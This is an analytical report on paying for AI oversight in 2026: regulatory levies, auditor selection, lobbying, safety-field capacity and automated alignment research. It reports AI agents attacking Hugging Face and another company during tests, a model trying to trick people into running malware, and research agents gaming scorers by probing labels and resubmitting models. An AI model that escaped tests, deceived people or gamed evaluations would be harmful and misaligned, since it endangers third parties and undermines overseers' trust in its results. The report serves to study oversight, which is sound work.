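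Fines come only after a company breaks the rules, so they are a poor way to pay for routine inspections. A yearly fee is better, and the EU already charges one under its Digital Services Act. The largest online platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, has no such fee for model makers.

A levy wouldn't have to be large. Anthropic's first-half revenue works out to about $33 billion a year, and 0.3% of that would cover the $100 million that Obernolte wants for CAISI. If the other labs paid too, the rate could be much lower. The FDA's experience suggests that the labs might demand quick approvals in return.

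In August 2026, three House Democrats proposed an AI levy that would create jobs in construction, child care and elder care rather than fund safety work. Their bill would tax either a developer's revenue or the tokens its models process (the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use), whichever raises more. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* calls it a messaging bill that nobody expects to pass in this Congress. Still, it suggests that money from an AI tax may not go to safety, because voters who fear for their jobs also have a claim on it.

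### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

A government can also make developers pay for oversight by requiring them to hire an auditor. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California is creating a register of AI auditors. A national bill drafted by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have CAISI license auditors and require frontier companies to have one, though the companies wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

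Choosing the auditor is a bigger problem than paying for the audit. If a lab can pick from ten approved auditors, each has a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others. A register of approved auditors can exclude incompetent ones, but it doesn't remove that incentive.

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories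 they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment mattered by itself. But an AI law could copy the whole arrangement. Labs would still cover the full cost by paying into a fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and repeat some of their tests.

The labs' voluntary arrangements are weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with deep access. This could reveal far more than testing from outside, but the companies can still ask the evaluators to leave. METR is less dependent on the labs because it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs donors to cover the cost and still needs the labs' permission.

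On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty, whereas Illinois will require its audits by law.

The White House's other voluntary scheme covers testing before release, and the administration hasn't published its rules. According to Transformer, the rules reportedly encourage companies to share a model with the government only when it is nearly ready for release. After that, their own employees can no longer use it. The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that this could lead companies to keep using earlier, less safe versions internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests, so a check just before release would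 have come too late to prevent the attack.

A bill introduced on November 10 would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model for testing before releasing it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Taxpayers would pay for the review, and if the agency had too few staff to meet the deadline, the developer could release an untested model.

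Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Outside testers can also make dangerous mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company during a cybersecurity test because an outside evaluator, Irregular, had reportedly set up the test environment incorrectly. The same fault had already affected Anthropic's models. Britain's government institute has had trouble too. When it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, the model tried to trick real people into approving and running malware in open-source software.

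### AI money in politics

Some AI investors and executives, whose wealth could pay for oversight, also fund campaigns against it. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By August 2026, its policy arm, Build American AI, had endorsed 43 candidates in that year's congressional elections.

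Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules. That was twice CAISI's yearly allocation and a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with. So AI growth pays for both sides, and on these early figures the opponents of regulation had much more money. Anthropic may also benefit from its gift, because a company can gain from a safety rule that its rivals find harder to meet.

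The companies also lobby members of Congress directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying, and Meta reported about $26 million. Their combined spending was more than three times CAISI's allocation, although much of Meta's lobbying concerned other subjects. Readers can't tell from spending totals which side a company takes in a given dispute. In the summer of 2026, a Senate framework for AI stalled partly because Anthropic, which supports regulation in general, disagreed with it.

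The November elections suggest that money has limited political influence. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

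AI's growth is creating demand for regulation, but mostly of data centres rather than of AI safety. People object to data centres because they use land, water and power, and in a Politico poll nearly 60% of Americans thought that data centres raised electricity bills. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters were worried about losing control of an AI system. A law that makes data centres pay for their own power lines would satisfy many of these voters without making AI models safer. Some politicians have taken up both causes, such as William Lawrence, who won a seat in Michigan by campaigning against a local data centre and has also called for a pause in AI development.

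### The industry's size or the summer's incidents

The industry's growth does not seem to have been enough to produce oversight, since the agencies' budgets did not rise with it. CAISI's allocation stayed flat for three years, and the British institute's planned budget barely changed until October 2026.

But growth helped create the agencies, since Britain and the United States announced them when AI was becoming popular and before any serious incident. It also led to much of the legislation now under discussion. In June 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to manage risk, and a House committee unanimously approved his separate bill on CAISI. The White House had already asked for the $28 million. All of this happened before late July, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

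The incidents then led politicians to ask for more oversight. The day after the disclosure, Obernolte cited the attack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. In August another member of Congress, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By November Trahan was rewriting the bill to strengthen incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

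The connection is clearest in Britain, where the October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A finance minister seems unlikely to have paid for that unit a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also connects the new money to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It mentions another scare two days before the announcement, when governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

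The two explanations overlap, because more capable models caused the incidents and a bigger industry made them front-page news. But the order of events is fairly similar to that in older industries. Growth first led to small agencies and draft laws, then frightening accidents brought more money and tougher drafts. Britain added funds within about three months of the Hugging Face disclosure, while Congress took far longer to pay for a better air traffic system.

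The United States had no national law on frontier models at the start of December. Trump's June executive order on AI security rules out mandatory licensing, so he might veto a law that required it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so with all members voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

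## Whether money and AI labour become safety work in time

The amount of new funding AI safety can use well depends on its trained people, organisations, grantmakers and computing power. A donor can double a budget much faster than the field can train experienced researchers, which takes years.

### Where large sums could get stuck

By a 2025 count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The technical group had been growing by about 21% a year, while the thirteen funders in Manifund's table expected to triple their giving in one year. Divided among 1,100 people, the $1.85 billion the funders expected to give in 2026 would be about $1.7 million each. The field has probably grown since the count, but most of the extra money would still have to pay for new people or for something other than people.

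AI safety has plenty of beginners. Research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Senior researchers who can supervise them are much harder to find, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little help. If a field has 100 supervisors who can each train four juniors at a time, and training takes three years, the field can take on at most 400 juniors in those three years, whatever its budget.

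Somebody also has to decide who gets the money. Manifund's estimates of the staff working on AI safety at the thirteen funders add up to about 140 people, or $13 million in expected grants for each of them. The ratio varies a lot between funders:

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | $83 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | 1 | $40 million |
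| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| SFF | $64 million | 10 | $6 million |
| Manifund | $8 million | 2 | $4 million |

These ratios are rough. The OpenAI Foundation may have staff it hasn't named, SFF also relies on twelve part-time advisers, and only 43 of Coefficient's 75 staff work on its AI grant teams. But if Anthropic's founders gave 30% of their pledge to AI safety over five years, distributing that $6.7 billion a year would take about 500 staff at the average ratio. Coefficient's AI grant teams have grown from the roughly 30 people counted in an earlier 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, but they are still far smaller than that.

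Funders can get round the shortage by making bigger grants. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, about 90 times its average grant in 2025. But few safety organisations could spend that much well, and in September 2026 Coefficient began looking for founders to start new ones, offering $200 million or more to those that grow large enough.

Small projects were still short of money. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. A large donation could therefore sit unspent at one funder while good small projects elsewhere go unfunded.

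SFF showed in 2026 that a funder can move far more money than it planned. It expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million. But the head of the organisation that runs the round admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators recommended never got funded.

### What a later year is worth

Delays like these matter less if safety work becomes much more productive later. The strongest argument for speed in the 2023 LessWrong comments was that losing a year now breaks even if half a year is regained when safety work is twice as productive. The commenter expected some of the lost time to be regained because building data centres, training engineers and developing products all take time.

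The table varies both numbers and shows the net gain in years of safety work at today's value:

| Time returned later | Later years worth the same | Worth 2 times as much | Worth 4 times as much | Worth 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a year | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Half a year | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| Three quarters of a year | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 |

The commenter thought most safety work in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, though the average gap was smaller. A tenfold gap would favour acceleration in every row. The commenter still thought acceleration had turned harmful around GPT-3, but accepted that hindsight might prove this wrong. If researchers could only start really good safety work once they had risky systems to study, reaching those systems sooner did little harm.

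The commenter's example of helpful acceleration was building GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but it would have advanced more slowly from there, because researchers would already have found the easy improvements and labs would already have been paying for big training runs. The post's writers agreed there had been a turning point, but put it at GPT-2.

Another commenter doubted that early gains slow later progress. Preliminary work on past advances in AI and other technologies had found no sign that a large advance made later ones slower. If that is right, the time lost to acceleration is never recovered, and acceleration is never worthwhile, however valuable later years are. But the work was unpublished and used a small dataset, so it can't settle the question.

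A later year's advantage over a present one also shrinks as the danger gets closer. Ten years before a catastrophe, a year near the end might be worth ten present years. One year before, the present is already near the end, so acceleration loses time as valuable as the time it gains. Somebody could therefore have favoured faster progress in 2015 and oppose it in 2026 without changing their other views. The main exception is if AI is about to make safety researchers far more productive, because a few extra months at the end could then be worth years of work today.

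### Two feedback loops

Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes more important for safety research to keep pace. In this newer form of the self-funding claim, AI progress supplies labour for safety work as well as money. Automation would also get round the shortage of trained people, since a lab with enough chips can run a thousand copies of one AI researcher.

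The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI helps build even better AI. In the safety loop, AI helps people make AI systems safer, judge how dangerous they are and hold back development when necessary. People can then safely use more capable AI for the next round of this work. For the safety loop to keep up, AI has to become useful for safety research while people can still control it. People also have to be able to tell good safety research from bad, and developers have to devote enough AI labour to safety work and slow down if it falls behind.

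*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a plan might work. People first check that today's AI isn't pursuing a hidden goal. That AI then helps them gather evidence on whether its successor is safe, the successor does the same for the next model, and each generation takes on more of the research.

The plan could fail even if all of these systems are honest. When developers train an AI on people's approval, its remaining mistakes tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of one model also share blind spots. If ten independent reviewers each had a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. For ten copies with the same blind spot, that chance could be close to 20%. In most sciences, a failed experiment eventually exposes the mistake, but in AI safety that experiment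 might be the release of a dangerous AI.

### Agents with a score to improve

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a test of AI agents on a real alignment problem: how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. They took the gap between the teacher's score and the student's best possible score, and measured how much of it the training recovered. If the teacher scores 60% and the student could score 80% with perfect labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

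In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour. At that price, $1 million buys about as many hours as 23 people work in a year.

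The comparison favours the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, and some used this to cheat. They worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks.

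The agents' best method still worked on maths and coding problems they hadn't trained on, so the improvement was real. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't get the best out of the method. Until somebody repeats the test successfully, the result is much better evidence about small models than about the ones labs sell.

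In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents, now running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying hidden instructions. Each team worked on one fault for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

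The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

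This wasn't a fair contest either, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the people, the agents could see how each method scored and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so almost any working method would have won.

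A smaller experiment in the same study came closer to what the safety loop requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the fully trained version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten faults.

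Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had only resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and the researchers warn that an AI trying harder to hide its cheating could do much worse. They also didn't test whether the fixes survive further training on other tasks, which a lab would need to know before relying on them.

### Agents without one

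Agents do much worse when their task has no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two research papers that weren't yet public. One question was how AI models' personas are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use and money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

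The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance, the persona paper got 2 and the other got 1. One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, unconvincing tests. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

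Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own answers, so nobody knows how well a human team would have done in six days. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with stronger models, which may do better.

### Whether capability research gains more

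The main objection to relying on AI labour is that it speeds up capability research more than safety research. A lab can train a model, measure how well it writes code, adjust the training and try again. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely measure whether a powerful AI would do something terrible if given the chance, which is what matters most in alignment. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results mean.

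One forecaster tried to estimate the difference by scoring five areas of safety research and five of capability research on how easily AI could speed them up. Capability research averaged 6.4 out of 10 and safety research 5.2. The scores combine seven factors, including the quality of feedback, which depends on how easily results can be measured. If I leave that factor out, the averages become 6.0 and 5.9, so it explains nearly all of the gap. However, the scores are guesses, some of them by chatbots.

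The experiments support part of this objection. Agents made quick progress on safety problems that came with a score, but failed at a question about detecting changes in data, which had little to do with safety. Their progress depends on whether somebody can measure success, and capability researchers have more problems where that is possible. But Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how heavily progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research. If it depends heavily on such research, agents' weakness at it will hold back capability research too.

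Safety research tends to need less computing power than capability research, so extra labour should help it more. In Tadepalli's model of AI progress, research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55, so ten times the labour with the same computing power makes research about 3.5 times as fast. If the exponent for safety research were 0.8, the same increase would make it 6.3 times as fast. This advantage could shrink as the problems get harder. Chen and colleagues worry that some faults will appear only when an AI works for days at a time, and that studying them will take many long and expensive runs. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

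A lab could make up for such a difference by waiting. Suppose a new model used to take 12 months to build, and AI labour then makes capability research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast. The next model takes three months, in which safety researchers make only as much progress as they would have made in six months at the old pace. Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model for capability research would add at most about four weeks' worth. To get the full 12 months' worth, the lab would have to delay the model by three months, and it would still finish in half the original time.
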